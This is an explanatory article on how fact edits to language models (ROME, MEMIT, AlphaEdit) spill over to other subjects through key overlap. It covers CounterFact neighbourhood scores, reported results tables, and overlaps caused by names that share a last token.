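# How Editing One Fact in a Language Model Changes Answers About Other Subjects with the Same Relation or a Similar Name

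## What a fact edit changes, and how the change can reach other subjects

A large language model learns many facts as it is trained to predict the next piece of a text. For example, it continues "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris". Some of these facts are wrong from the start or go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct a handful of them is very expensive. Researchers have therefore built *editors*, procedures that change a trained model so that it gives a new answer to one question and leaves its other answers unchanged. A *fact edit* is one such change. Many experiments use false facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome, because the model gives them a low probability before the edit, which makes the effect of the edit easier to measure.

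*Bleeding* is an unwanted change in a model's answers about subjects other than the one edited. For example, after an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model may also place the Louvre there.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). An edit replaces only the object, and the new object, such as Rome, is the *edited answer*. A *neighbour* is an unedited subject asked about with the same relation, such as the Louvre when someone asks where it is. The same paper introduced the editor ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), whose algebra is simple enough to predict how much of an edit a neighbour should receive.

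### Tokens, keys and values

A model splits text into *tokens*, which are often smaller than words. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the name Pietro Mennea, which becomes Piet, ro, Men, nea. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and its position. A stack of layers then adds to the vector. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which much of this work began, has 48 layers. Each layer makes two additions. *Attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, but never from later ones. The *feed-forward* part works on each token's vector separately.

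The feed-forward part consists of two matrices with a non-linear function between them. In GPT-2 XL, the first matrix expands a vector of 1,600 numbers to 6,400, and the second reduces it back to 1,600. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading this as a memory in which each row of the first matrix responds to some pattern in the text, and each response retrieves a stored vector from the second. They sampled 160 rows from a 16-layer model and asked annotators what patterns they saw in the passages that activated each row most strongly. In the lower nine layers, the patterns were mostly shallow, often just the same last word. In higher layers, they were more often topics, such as television shows. A lookup in a low layer may therefore depend more on how a name ends than on who it refers to.

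The word "key" has since changed meaning. Geva, Schuster and colleagues used it for a row of fixed weights. In ROME, a key is the whole vector of 6,400 activations that enters the second matrix, and the *value* is the vector that comes out. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also describes keys as activations, the sense that matters for editing. If $W$ is the second matrix, $k$ a key and $v$ its value, the lookup is a single multiplication, $Wk = v$.

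### Why editors read the key at the end of the name

Meng, Bau and colleagues used an experiment they call causal tracing to find where to edit. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts: once normally, once with noise added to the subject's tokens, and once with the noise but with one internal vector restored to its clean state. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring consecutive feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When they then tried edits at different tokens and layers, editing at the last subject token in the middle layers worked best.

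Experiments by Geva and colleagues in 2023 help explain why. A token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the last token of a name is the only one in the name that can draw on all of it. Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the vector at that position. When the researchers switched off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL, the share of subject-related words among the vector's 50 top-scoring words fell by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent. Information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt first, and attention heads there then extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

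In "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the relation comes after the name, so the key at the end of "Tower" can't contain any information about the relation. The model therefore uses the same key whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city or its architect.

The decisive token sometimes comes before the last subject token. Meng, Bau and colleagues show traces in which it is "Windows" for "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for "Mitsubishi Electric". In these cases, an editor that writes at the last token changes a position the model barely used. Model families may also differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. The GPT and Llama results fitted the feed-forward account. In the Qwen-based models, early attention layers contributed more at the last subject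 token, so the feed-forward key is probably a less complete guide to recall there.

### The ROME and MEMIT updates

ROME changes one matrix in one layer, which is layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. It needs a key $k_e$ for the edited subject and a value $v_e$ that will produce the edited answer. It computes the key by running the model on short random texts that end in the subject's name and averaging the activations. It finds the value by using gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's own output at the last token of the subject's name. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what it was.

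What remains is to make the matrix return $v_e$ for $k_e$ while disturbing everything else as little as possible. "As little as possible" has an exact meaning: among all matrices $W'$ with $W'k_e = v_e$, take the one with the smallest squared error on the pairs already in store. The solution is

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_e)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_e - Wk_e}{(C^{-1}k_e)^T k_e}.$$

Here $W$ is the old matrix and $W'$ the new one. The difference $v_e - Wk_e$ is what the layer should return for the Eiffel Tower minus what it returns now. $C$ is $KK^T$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys already stored, and it measures how large the keys tend to be in each direction. Nobody has a list of those keys, so Meng, Bau and colleagues estimated $C$, up to scale, from 100,000 activation vectors computed on Wikipedia articles, using all kinds of tokens and not only names. The denominator is a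 single number that makes $W'k_e$ equal $v_e$ exactly. The superscript $T$ turns a column vector into a row, and a column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is where the editor's name comes from.

The old matrix $W$ is the least-squares solution, so it satisfies $WC = VK^T$, where $V$ holds the stored values. Requiring $W'k_e = v_e$ adds one term, giving $W'C = VK^T + \Lambda k_e^T$. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ on the right gives the update, and the requirement then determines $\Lambda$. The code that Meng, Bau and colleagues released departed from this formula by not using the same $k_e$ throughout. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced some collapses of edited models to this discrepancy, which the corrected version, r-ROME, removes.

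ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, built for thousands, uses

$$W' = W + R\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of all the edited subjects, and the columns of $R$ are the corresponding differences between the wanted and current values. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^T$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much old associations count relative to new ones; a typical weight is 15,000. ROME requires each edited key to return its new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the squared error over old and new pairs together. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

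The relaxation makes little difference for a single edit. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) compared ROME and MEMIT on 1,000 single edits, each confined to one layer. The *neighbourhood score* is the share of neighbour prompts on which the true answer stays more probable than the edited one. ROME and MEMIT scored 75.3 and 75.2 per cent on GPT-2 XL, 81.9 and 82.1 per cent on GPT-J, and 80.8 and 82.8 per cent on Llama-2 7B. A later editor, AlphaEdit, keeps this general scheme and adds a projection meant to protect stored facts.

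### How much of the edit another subject receives

Take any other subject, with key $k_j$. Before the edit the layer returned $Wk_j$ for it. The edit changes that output by

$$W'k_j - Wk_j = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_e)^T k_j = p\,(v_e - Wk_e), \qquad p = \frac{k_e^T C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_e}.$$

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived this expression in *Knowledge in Superposition* while studying why models break down after many successive edits. The number $p$ is the *key overlap*. The edit changes the layer's output for the Louvre by the same vector it added for the Eiffel Tower, multiplied by $p$. The full vector is added when $p = 1$, nothing is added when $p = 0$, and the vector's direction is reversed when $p$ is negative. This is exact for the edited layer because ROME does not change the earlier layers, so the Louvre's key stays the same.

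The same rule applies to MEMIT when it makes one edit in one layer. The edited subject then gets slightly less than the full change, and the change to every other subject shrinks in proportion, so the ratio between them is still $p$. When an editor makes one edit after another, the unwanted shifts add up, each with its own $p$.

When the name comes first in the prompt, $p$ does not include the relation, but the relation strongly affects what the shift does. ROME sets $v_e$ so that the model answers a question about location with "Rome". If a fifth of that change is added to the Louvre's vector, the model may become somewhat more likely to answer "Rome" when asked where the Louvre is, while its answer about the Louvre's architect may hardly change.

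Keys in ordinary text are large in some directions and small in most others. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the directions in which keys are commonly large and magnifies those in which they rarely are. Statisticians call this whitening. Two keys then overlap little if they share only what nearly all keys have in common, while a rare shared feature adds a lot to their overlap.

For example, suppose each key has two numbers, with $k_e = (1,1)$ and $k_j = (1,0)$. The two subjects agree in the first direction and differ in the second. Let $C$ be diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the first direction is the more common one. Then $C^{-1}k_e = (0.25, 1)$. Its product with $k_j$ is 0.25 and its product with $k_e$ is 1.25, so $p = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. If $C$ is instead the identity matrix, which removes the correction for common directions, the products are 1 and 2, so $p = 0.5$.

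Suppose the edit moves the gap between the two answers for the Eiffel Tower by 10 *logits* in favour of Rome. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, and a lead of one logit means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Suppose also that Paris, the true answer for the neighbour, leads by 3 logits before the edit. With $p = 0.2$, the neighbour's gap moves by 2, and Paris still leads by 1. With $p = 0.5$, it moves by 5, and Rome leads by 2. The answer flips once $p$ exceeds 0.3, the neighbour's original lead divided by the size of the edit. The edit can therefore flip the answer for one neighbour but not for another with the same overlap, if the true answer had a larger lead for the second.

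The effect of overlap also depends on which subject is edited. If we edit the second subject of the toy case instead of the first, $p$ is 1 whichever $C$ we use, because the first subject's key contains the whole of the second's and so takes on the whole change. A test showing that edits to A leave B unchanged therefore doesn't guarantee that edits to B will leave A unchanged.

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the whitening altogether by replacing $C$ with the identity matrix, as in the second half of the toy case. They point out that $C^{-1}$ also magnifies small differences between two phrasings of a question about the edited subject, so an edit can fail when a user rewords the question. They argue that dropping it is safe for other subjects because the keys of different subjects hardly overlap anyway. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a cosine similarity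 of about 0.04 between these keys (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle).

That is an average, though, and bleeding depends on the particular pairs that lie far above it. The average also doesn't fit well with the angles that Hu and colleagues measured in the last layer of two Llama models, where the keys of different facts were mostly at right angles after whitening but showed no such tendency before it. Keys in the early and middle layers, where editing methods make their changes, may behave differently from keys in the last layer.

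### The assumption of linearity

The overlap gives the exact shift in one layer's output. Estimating the change in logits from that shift is an approximation, because it assumes that a fifth of the shift has a fifth of the effect. This treats all the later layers as one linear map that acts the same way on both subjects. The later layers are nonlinear, and the accuracy of the approximation depends on the relation.

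Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this for 47 relations in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a single linear map (plus a constant) from the subject's vector to the answer, then checked it on other subjects. The map reproduced the model's answer for most subjects in 48 per cent of the relations. It did badly on others, such as who runs a company, even though the model answered correctly, so the toy calculation is a rough guide at best for those relations.

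A good map can still misjudge the size of a change. Transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard length (layer normalisation), so halving a shift need not halve its effect. Hernandez and colleagues found that their maps underestimated changes, so they multiplied the predicted changes by a constant.

More recent evidence partly supports the linear picture. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports linear probes that predict the answer's direction in the model's output vocabulary directly from the vector at the last subject token. In the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right answer always comes first, was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. Such probes show that the answer is present in linear form, but not that it moves in step with a small push, which a prediction of bleeding requires.

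### What two subjects can have in common

Two subjects can share a relation, a kind or some surface tokens, and experiments often vary all three at once. The Eiffel Tower shares a relation with anything else that has a location, because we can ask where each one is. Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant share a kind, since both are basketball players, but their names have no word in common. Michael Jordan and the River Jordan share the surface token "Jordan" and little else.

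An edit can affect another subject through the key when the two subjects are of the same kind or their names share tokens, because the vector at the end of a name carries traces of its spelling as well as what early layers have added about its bearer. Which of these matters more should depend on the layer, if the shallow patterns that Geva, Schuster and colleagues found in lower layers also hold for names. A shared relation acts mainly through the value, because it leads the model to retrieve the type of attribute that the edit wrote.

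Meng, Bau and colleagues chose as neighbours subjects with the same relation and the same true answer, such as the Louvre for an edit to the Eiffel Tower. They reasoned that these subjects lie close to the edited one inside the model, so their answers should be the most likely to change with it. This makes the test demanding, but when a neighbour's answer does change, we can't tell which resemblance caused it. The same problem arises with Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, whose overlap Hu and colleagues put above 0.95 in the first layer of several models, because both are Russian speakers and their names end alike.

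### Disturbed answers and replaced answers

In the toy case with $p = 0.2$, the neighbour kept its true answer, but the odds of Paris against Rome fell from about 20 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. An answer that stays on top with reduced odds like this is *disturbed*. With $p = 0.5$, Rome overtook Paris, so the answer was *replaced*. A user who sees only the model's top answer won't notice that an answer has been disturbed, but a second edit with a similar overlap would be enough to replace it.

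The neighbourhood score counts a success whenever the true answer is more probable than the edited one, however small the difference. A model that now puts the Louvre in London still counts as a success, as long as Paris remains more probable than Rome. Meng and colleagues also report the average difference between the two probabilities, which shows whether the true answer's lead has shrunk but does not detect a third answer either. A high neighbourhood score is therefore good evidence that the edited answer did not spread, but weaker evidence that the edit left answers about neighbouring subjects unharmed.

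## A landmark moved to another city: the first tests on neighbouring subjects

Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Given "The Eiffel Tower is right across from", the edited model continued with "St. Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy". When they edited the model to place Liberty Island in Scotland, it said Loch Lomond was nearby. Both edits changed answers to prompts that had not been used to make them. An edit is meant to do this for its own subject, but one with such broad effects might also change the model's answers about other subjects, such as where the Louvre is.

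The test in common use at the time could hardly have detected this. In zsRE, a question-answering dataset, each edit came with one unrelated question drawn at random. For example, an edit about the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service came with a question about when a strike in Australia ended. Meng and colleagues tested seven editors on zsRE, counting variants. Accuracy on the unrelated questions was 24.2 per cent before any edit and between 23.2 and 24.9 per cent after editing with each of the seven.

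### How CounterFact is built

Meng and colleagues therefore compiled CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record contains one false fact to insert and a set of prompts for testing the result. The true facts came from ParaRel, an existing collection with several handwritten prompt templates for each relation. To make each fact false, they kept the subject and relation but took a new answer from another fact with the same relation, so that a city replaced a city. One template supplied the prompt for the edit, and two others tested whether the model still gave the new answer when the prompt was reworded.

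The researchers searched Wikidata, a public database, for neighbours with the same relation and true answer as the edited subject. They inserted the neighbours' names into the relation's templates and sampled ten prompts per record. The whole dataset contains 82,650 different neighbour prompts, which is far fewer than ten times the number of records, so many of the prompts test more than one edit.

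One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The edit prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and one of the reworded prompts is "Gazi University is headquartered in". The neighbour prompts are about nine organisations in Ankara: two television channels, an airline, a bank (used in two prompts), the national intelligence agency, the Turkish Red Crescent, a historical society and two football clubs. Their wording varies, as in "TRT Avaz is based in" and "AnadoluJet's headquarters are in".

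Let $o^c$ be the true answer, $o^*$ the edited answer and $x$ a neighbour prompt. The neighbourhood score and the *neighbourhood magnitude* are the averages

$$\mathrm{NS} = \operatorname{mean}_x \mathbf{1}\big[P(o^c \mid x) > P(o^* \mid x)\big], \qquad \mathrm{NM} = \operatorname{mean}_x \big(P(o^c \mid x) - P(o^* \mid x)\big),$$

where $P$ is a probability under the edited model and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the model prefers Ankara to Glasgow on eight of the ten prompts, the record scores 80 per cent. If Ankara's probability is higher by 4 percentage points on average, the magnitude is 4. It becomes negative when the edited answer is ahead on average.

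An unedited model scores below 100 per cent because it doesn't know every fact. GPT-2 XL starts at 78.1 per cent, with a magnitude of 5.0, and an edit's damage is the drop from that baseline.

### Which editors bled most in 2022

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with two kinds of fine-tuning and two learned editors. Plain fine-tuning trains one feed-forward layer on the edited sentence until the model gives the new answer. Constrained fine-tuning does the same but limits how much any single weight can change. The learned editors, KE (Knowledge Editor) and MEND, are separate neural networks that must first be trained to turn a requested edit into weight changes. Meng and colleagues tested each learned editor as its developers had set it up, along with a second version that they trained on CounterFact.

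The tests covered 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J, with one edit made at a time. The table gives percentages, except for the magnitude, which is in percentage points. The first column of numbers is the share of reworded prompts on which the model gives the edited answer a higher probability than the original one.

| Editor | Reworded prompts, GPT-2 XL | Neighbourhood score, GPT-2 XL | Neighbourhood magnitude, GPT-2 XL | Neighbourhood score, GPT-J |
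|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 78.1 | 5.0 | 83.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.9 | 40.4 | −6.2 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 48.7 | 70.3 | 3.5 | 78.6 |
| KE | 75.4 | 30.9 | −11.0 | not tested |
| KE trained on CounterFact | 95.8 | 6.9 | −63.2 | not tested |
| MEND | 65.4 | 37.9 | −11.6 | 53.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 97.0 | 5.5 | −69.9 | not tested |
| ROME | 96.4 | 75.4 | 4.2 | 78.9 |

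The learned editors trained on CounterFact changed answers about neighbouring subjects the most. After an edit by that version of MEND, the true answer remained more probable than the edited one on only 5.5 per cent of neighbour prompts, and the edited answer was more probable by about 70 percentage points on average. Training had made the edits far more robust to rewording, but they seem to have attached the new answer to the relation, almost regardless of the subject.

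Generated text shows the same failure. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model edited with MEND wrote, "Robert A. Millikan's area of work is medicine." The model edited with KE made the same claim and said that Millikan went to medical school. Millikan was a physicist, but the unedited GPT-2 XL had described him as an astronomer, and it still did after ROME's edit. This is the correct outcome because an edit should leave the model's other answers unchanged, even when they are wrong.

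Key overlap may be one reason plain fine-tuning also did badly. Unlike ROME, fine-tuning adjusts the layer using the keys of every token in the prompt, including words such as "is located in the city of". In an early layer, the keys for those words are probably much the same whichever subject precedes them, so a prompt that asks about a neighbour in the same words would receive nearly all of that part of the change. Fine-tuning was applied to layer 1 in GPT-2 XL but layer 21 in GPT-J, so the much lower score on GPT-J may not be due to model size.

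ROME's advantage over constrained fine-tuning is less obvious than its overall result suggests. On GPT-J, their neighbourhood scores of 78.9 and 78.6 are well within each other's margin of error. But ROME's edits held on 99.1 per cent of reworded prompts, against 47.9 per cent for constrained fine-tuning. An editing method can leave neighbours unaffected simply by changing little. Knowledge Neurons, which alters the weights of a few selected neurons, is an extreme case. It scored 72.9 per cent on neighbours in GPT-2 XL, but the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original on only 28.7 per cent of the edit prompts themselves, compared with 22.2 per cent before editing.

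These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models were small even then, the released ROME code had an inconsistency in its keys that r-ROME later removed, and researchers have since revised the fine-tuning method.

### From one edit to 10,000

To test updates of more than one fact, Meng and colleagues increased the number of CounterFact edits in GPT-J in steps from 1 to 10,000 in the MEMIT paper. ROME, applied to one fact after another, worked well up to 10 edits but was deteriorating by 32. MEND was declining by 6. MEMIT, which inserts all the facts at once, performed best on large sets, although ROME's edits carried over to reworded prompts better when there were only a few.

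After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, the neighbourhood score fell from 83.5 to 73.7 per cent on GPT-J and from 81.6 to 70.8 per cent on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. Together with the scores for single edits that Gupta and colleagues measured in a different set-up, these results suggest that one edit lowers the score very little and that 10,000 edits lower it by about ten points.

The other methods' scores on neighbours at 10,000 edits are easy to misread. MEND scored 83.0 per cent because its combined update had almost no effect on the model by then: GPT-J preferred the new answer on 15.7 per cent of edit prompts, compared with 15.2 per cent with no edits. ROME scored 50.2 per cent on neighbours, 50.2 per cent on the edit prompts and 50.4 per cent on reworded ones, about what choosing between the two answers at random would give. The model had stopped distinguishing between true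 and edited answers, rather than spreading edited answers from one subject to another. Fine-tuning with a penalty on large weight changes scored 46.9 per cent on neighbours. It made the model prefer the new answer on 99.4 per cent of edit prompts, but the generated text became extremely repetitive.

### Scores on a Llama 3 model in 2026

Most recent papers use the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a model family that Meta released in 2024. It is far smaller than today's leading models, so its scores are weak evidence of how those would respond to editing. Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, made 2,000 CounterFact edits to this model in 20 successive batches of 100. The table shows their percentages for three editors. The scores for the unedited model come from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*.

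| Editor, after 2,000 edits | Edit prompts | Reworded prompts | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no edits) | 7.0 | 9.4 | 89.7 |
| ROME | 66.2 | 63.5 | 48.6 |
| MEMIT | 65.5 | 63.9 | 51.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 86.2 | 77.2 |

The scores for ROME and MEMIT are again close to chance, probably because the edits damaged the model in general. Zhang and colleagues tested MEMIT over the same number of edits in the same number of rounds. Edit success and the model's results on general language tests held steady at first, fell rapidly after the tenth round and had almost entirely collapsed by the twentieth. A neighbourhood score taken at that point mainly reflects this general damage.

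AlphaEdit avoids the collapse at this scale by means of a projection matrix $P$, which it chooses so that $PK_0 = 0$ for a sample $K_0$ of keys belonging to stored facts. Every update passes through $P$, so it cannot change what the layer returns for those keys. For a first edit, the update in *MetaKE* implies a key overlap of

$$p = \frac{k_e^T P\,k_j}{k_e^T P\,k_e},$$

with $P$ in the place that $C^{-1}$ has for ROME. The overlap is zero for any neighbour whose key $k_j$ is a combination of the protected keys. A neighbour whose key lies partly outside them can still receive some of the edit. In practice, the protection is also only approximate, because AlphaEdit has to treat directions in which the sampled keys are small as if they were empty.

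The protection also weakens as edits accumulate. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, Zhang and colleagues measured 52.3 per cent for AlphaEdit and 48.1 per cent for MEMIT. Even after 2,000 edits, no editor in the *MetaKE* comparison scored above 78.8 per cent, about 11 points below the unedited model.

How edits are inserted into the model can matter more than how many there are. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted 2,000 edits into the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B in a single batch. MEMIT then scored 87.7 per cent and AlphaEdit 87.2, compared with 89.3 for the unedited model. In *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) also tested 2,000 edits in a batch setting. MEMIT scored a similar 88.3 per cent, but AlphaEdit scored only 67.3. AlphaEdit's scores may differ by 20 points partly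 because its edits were stronger in the second experiment, where they held on 92.9 per cent of reworded prompts, compared with 77.2 per cent in the first.

A neighbourhood score means little without the success rate of the edits. Yu and colleagues also report a neighbourhood score of 88.0 per cent for ROME, one of the highest, but its edits succeeded on only 9.6 per cent of prompts. Zhang and colleagues give a less extreme example with NSE, an editor that changes selected neurons. After 10,000 edits, its neighbourhood score was still 86.1 per cent, but the edits held on only 44.4 per cent of reworded prompts. When they added a safeguard for the most important directions in the weight matrices, the edits held on 92.3 per cent of reworded prompts, and the neighbourhood score fell to 65.7 per cent.

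### What a comparison of two answers misses

After a model was fine-tuned to give Pierre Curie's field as medicine, it gave Millikan's as the study of the human mind. That is neither physics nor medicine, so the neighbourhood score can miss the change. To measure how often such changes happen, Liu, Xu and colleagues checked whether the most probable next token after each neighbour prompt was the same before and after editing. The top token stayed the same on only 76.8 per cent of prompts for MEMIT, whose neighbourhood score had dropped by 1.6 points, and on 71.2 per cent for AlphaEdit.

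Some of those changes are harmless, for example when a model starts its answer with "the" instead of the name of a city, so the share of neighbours with a damaged answer is probably well below a quarter. But the neighbourhood score also changes very little when the editor protects old facts less. Liu, Xu and colleagues lowered $\lambda$, the weight that MEMIT gives to old associations, from 1.5 million to 150. The neighbourhood score fell from 89.7 to 87.1 per cent, while the share of unchanged top tokens fell from 95.4 to 74.1 per cent. Two editors with nearly equal neighbourhood scores may have disturbed the model by quite different amounts.

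The unedited model also can't answer many of the prompts correctly. In a sample of 2,000, the unedited Llama 3 gave an answer consistent with the recorded one only 51 per cent of the time. On the remaining prompts, it still gave the true answer a higher probability than the edited one 81.2 per cent of the time, perhaps because the true answer is often the more common phrase or the more plausible guess. Such a prompt can count as a success before and after an edit even if the model could never answer it correctly.

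Papers also use the name "specificity" for different measures. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) uses it for the accuracy of the model's top answer. *SUIT* (2025) defines it as the usual comparison of two answers but bases its main results on a stricter test of generated answers. The unedited Llama 3 scores 89.3 per cent when the test compares two answers and 21.3 per cent when the model must produce the recorded answer exactly. Yu and colleagues give the formula for top-answer accuracy, but their scores near 88 per cent almost certainly come from the two-answer comparison.

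Every neighbour of the Eiffel Tower in CounterFact has Paris as its true answer, so the test doesn't measure whether the edit also moves Big Ben to Rome. That effect could well be smaller. Suppose that the edit lowers the logit for Paris by 5 and raises the logit for Rome by 5 when the prompt asks where the Eiffel Tower is. At a key overlap of 0.5, Paris's lead over Rome for the Louvre shrinks by 5 logits, 2.5 from the drop in Paris and 2.5 from the rise in Rome. With the same overlap, London's lead over Rome for Big Ben shrinks by only 2.5, because lowering the logit for Paris doesn't change the logit for London. CounterFact may therefore overstate the risk to landmarks in other cities, but it has no prompts that test this. Its neighbour prompts also never mention the edited subject, a gap that a later extension, CounterFact+, addresses.

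Meng and colleagues also did not match neighbours to the edited subject by kind or by name. None of the nine organisations in the Gazi University record is a university, and none shares a word with its name. Another record changes the position of the American football player Percy Snow from linebacker to goaltender. All of its neighbours are linebackers, because the true answer applies to only one kind of person, and some are like Snow in almost every respect except their names. The neighbourhood score averages over both sorts of record, which hides any difference between them.

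## Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky: names that end alike

The neighbours in CounterFact share a relation and a true answer with the edited subject, but rarely have a similar name. Hu and colleagues came across an effect of names while measuring how much the keys of different facts overlap. They drew 128 facts at random from those in CounterFact that all their models completed correctly. For each fact, they recorded the key at the subject's last token in every layer, for example at the end of "Darrieux" in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French". They then computed the key overlap $p$ between each fact and every other, in both directions, which gives 128 × 127 = 16,256 values per layer.

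They did this for eleven models: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia (a family of open research models), two of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-J. Most overlaps were close to zero, but every layer of every model had exceptions. Some pairs of facts had among the largest overlaps in several models, even when the models had different designs and training texts.

### Pairs that overlap in several models

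One of these pairs is the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the Soviet dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and the facts concern their native language, Russian. Hu and colleagues report a first-layer overlap above 0.95 for the two men in three GPT-2 models and GPT-J. The values in their detailed lists vary slightly more, from 0.87 to 0.98 in GPT-2, depending on the model and which man is edited, to 1.00 in GPT-J. The overlap between Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 is also 1.00 in GPT-J, although different companies make them.

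The two directions together show how alike the keys are. If $p_{ej}$ is the share of an edit to $e$ that reaches $j$, and $p_{je}$ the share in the other direction, then

$$p_{ej}\,p_{je} = \frac{(k_e^T C^{-1} k_j)^2}{(k_e^T C^{-1} k_e)(k_j^T C^{-1} k_j)} = \cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two keys after whitening. In the smallest GPT-2, Bukovsky receives 0.98 of an edit to Mayakovsky, and Mayakovsky receives 0.87 of an edit to Bukovsky, so the cosine is about 0.92. In GPT-J, both values are 1.00. The keys then have the same direction and the same length, so they are the same vector, at least to two decimal places.

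Hu and colleagues conclude that if someone edited this layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model would also give French as Bukovsky's. They inferred this from the overlap and did not run the edit; their case study only lists the 20 largest overlaps in the first layer of four models. The inference is sound for the edited layer's output, which would change by the same vector for both men. It is less certain for the model's answer, because later layers also use the rest of each name and could still distinguish the two men.

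### Related meanings or a shared last token

Hu and colleagues attribute these overlaps to the model treating facts with closely related meanings alike. But Mayakovsky and Bukovsky also end in the same letters, as do "8.1" and "10.1". Their lists contain enough other pairs to compare meaning and spelling as explanations. For each pair, the table gives the first-layer overlap in whichever direction is larger. "At most" means that the pair was not in the top 20, so its overlap can't exceed the lowest value listed for that model.

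| Pair | Shared ending | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky, Vladimir Bukovsky | kovsky | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Pierre Trabaud, Patrick Rambaud | baud | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov, Nikolay Nekrasov | ov | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Windows 8.1, Mac OS X 10.1 | .1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Internet Explorer 5, Microsoft Internet Explorer 6 | none | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.68 | at most 0.07 |
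| Windows 2000, Windows Server 2012 | none | 0.71 | 0.59 | at most 0.35 | at most 0.07 |
| Nokia N70, Nokia N80 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.56 | at most 0.35 | at most 0.07 |
| Windows 2000, Honda S2000 | 2000 | at most 0.61 | at most 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

In GPT-J, two operating systems from rival companies have an overlap of 1.00, while two successive versions of the same browser have an overlap of at most 0.07. If meaning were the cause, the browsers should overlap at least as much as the operating systems.

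The last tokens explain this better. GPT-J uses the same tokeniser as GPT-2, which separates digits from punctuation, so "8.1" and "10.1" both end in the token "1". The two Vladimirs' names share a last token, probably "ovsky", and the two Frenchmen's names share one within "baud". The browser names end in different tokens, "5" and "6", as do the Nokia phone names, "70" and "80".

Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000, a sports car, seem to be an exception. Both end in "2000" but overlap by only 0.13 in GPT-J. According to Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.tokenization_gpt2*, a published version of the tokeniser, tokens include the space before a word. The "2000" in "Windows 2000" follows a space and the one in "S2000" does not, so they are different tokens.

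GPT-J's list contains seven pairs with an overlap of 1.00 in both directions, and the names in each pair end alike. Besides the four in the table, they are Croatia and the Independent State of Croatia, Afghanistan and the Kingdom of Afghanistan, and the University of Washington in two separate facts. The next highest overlap is 0.13. Near the bottom of the list, at 0.07, are Internet Explorer 6 and the Honda CB550, a motorcycle, which have little in common except that both names end in a number.

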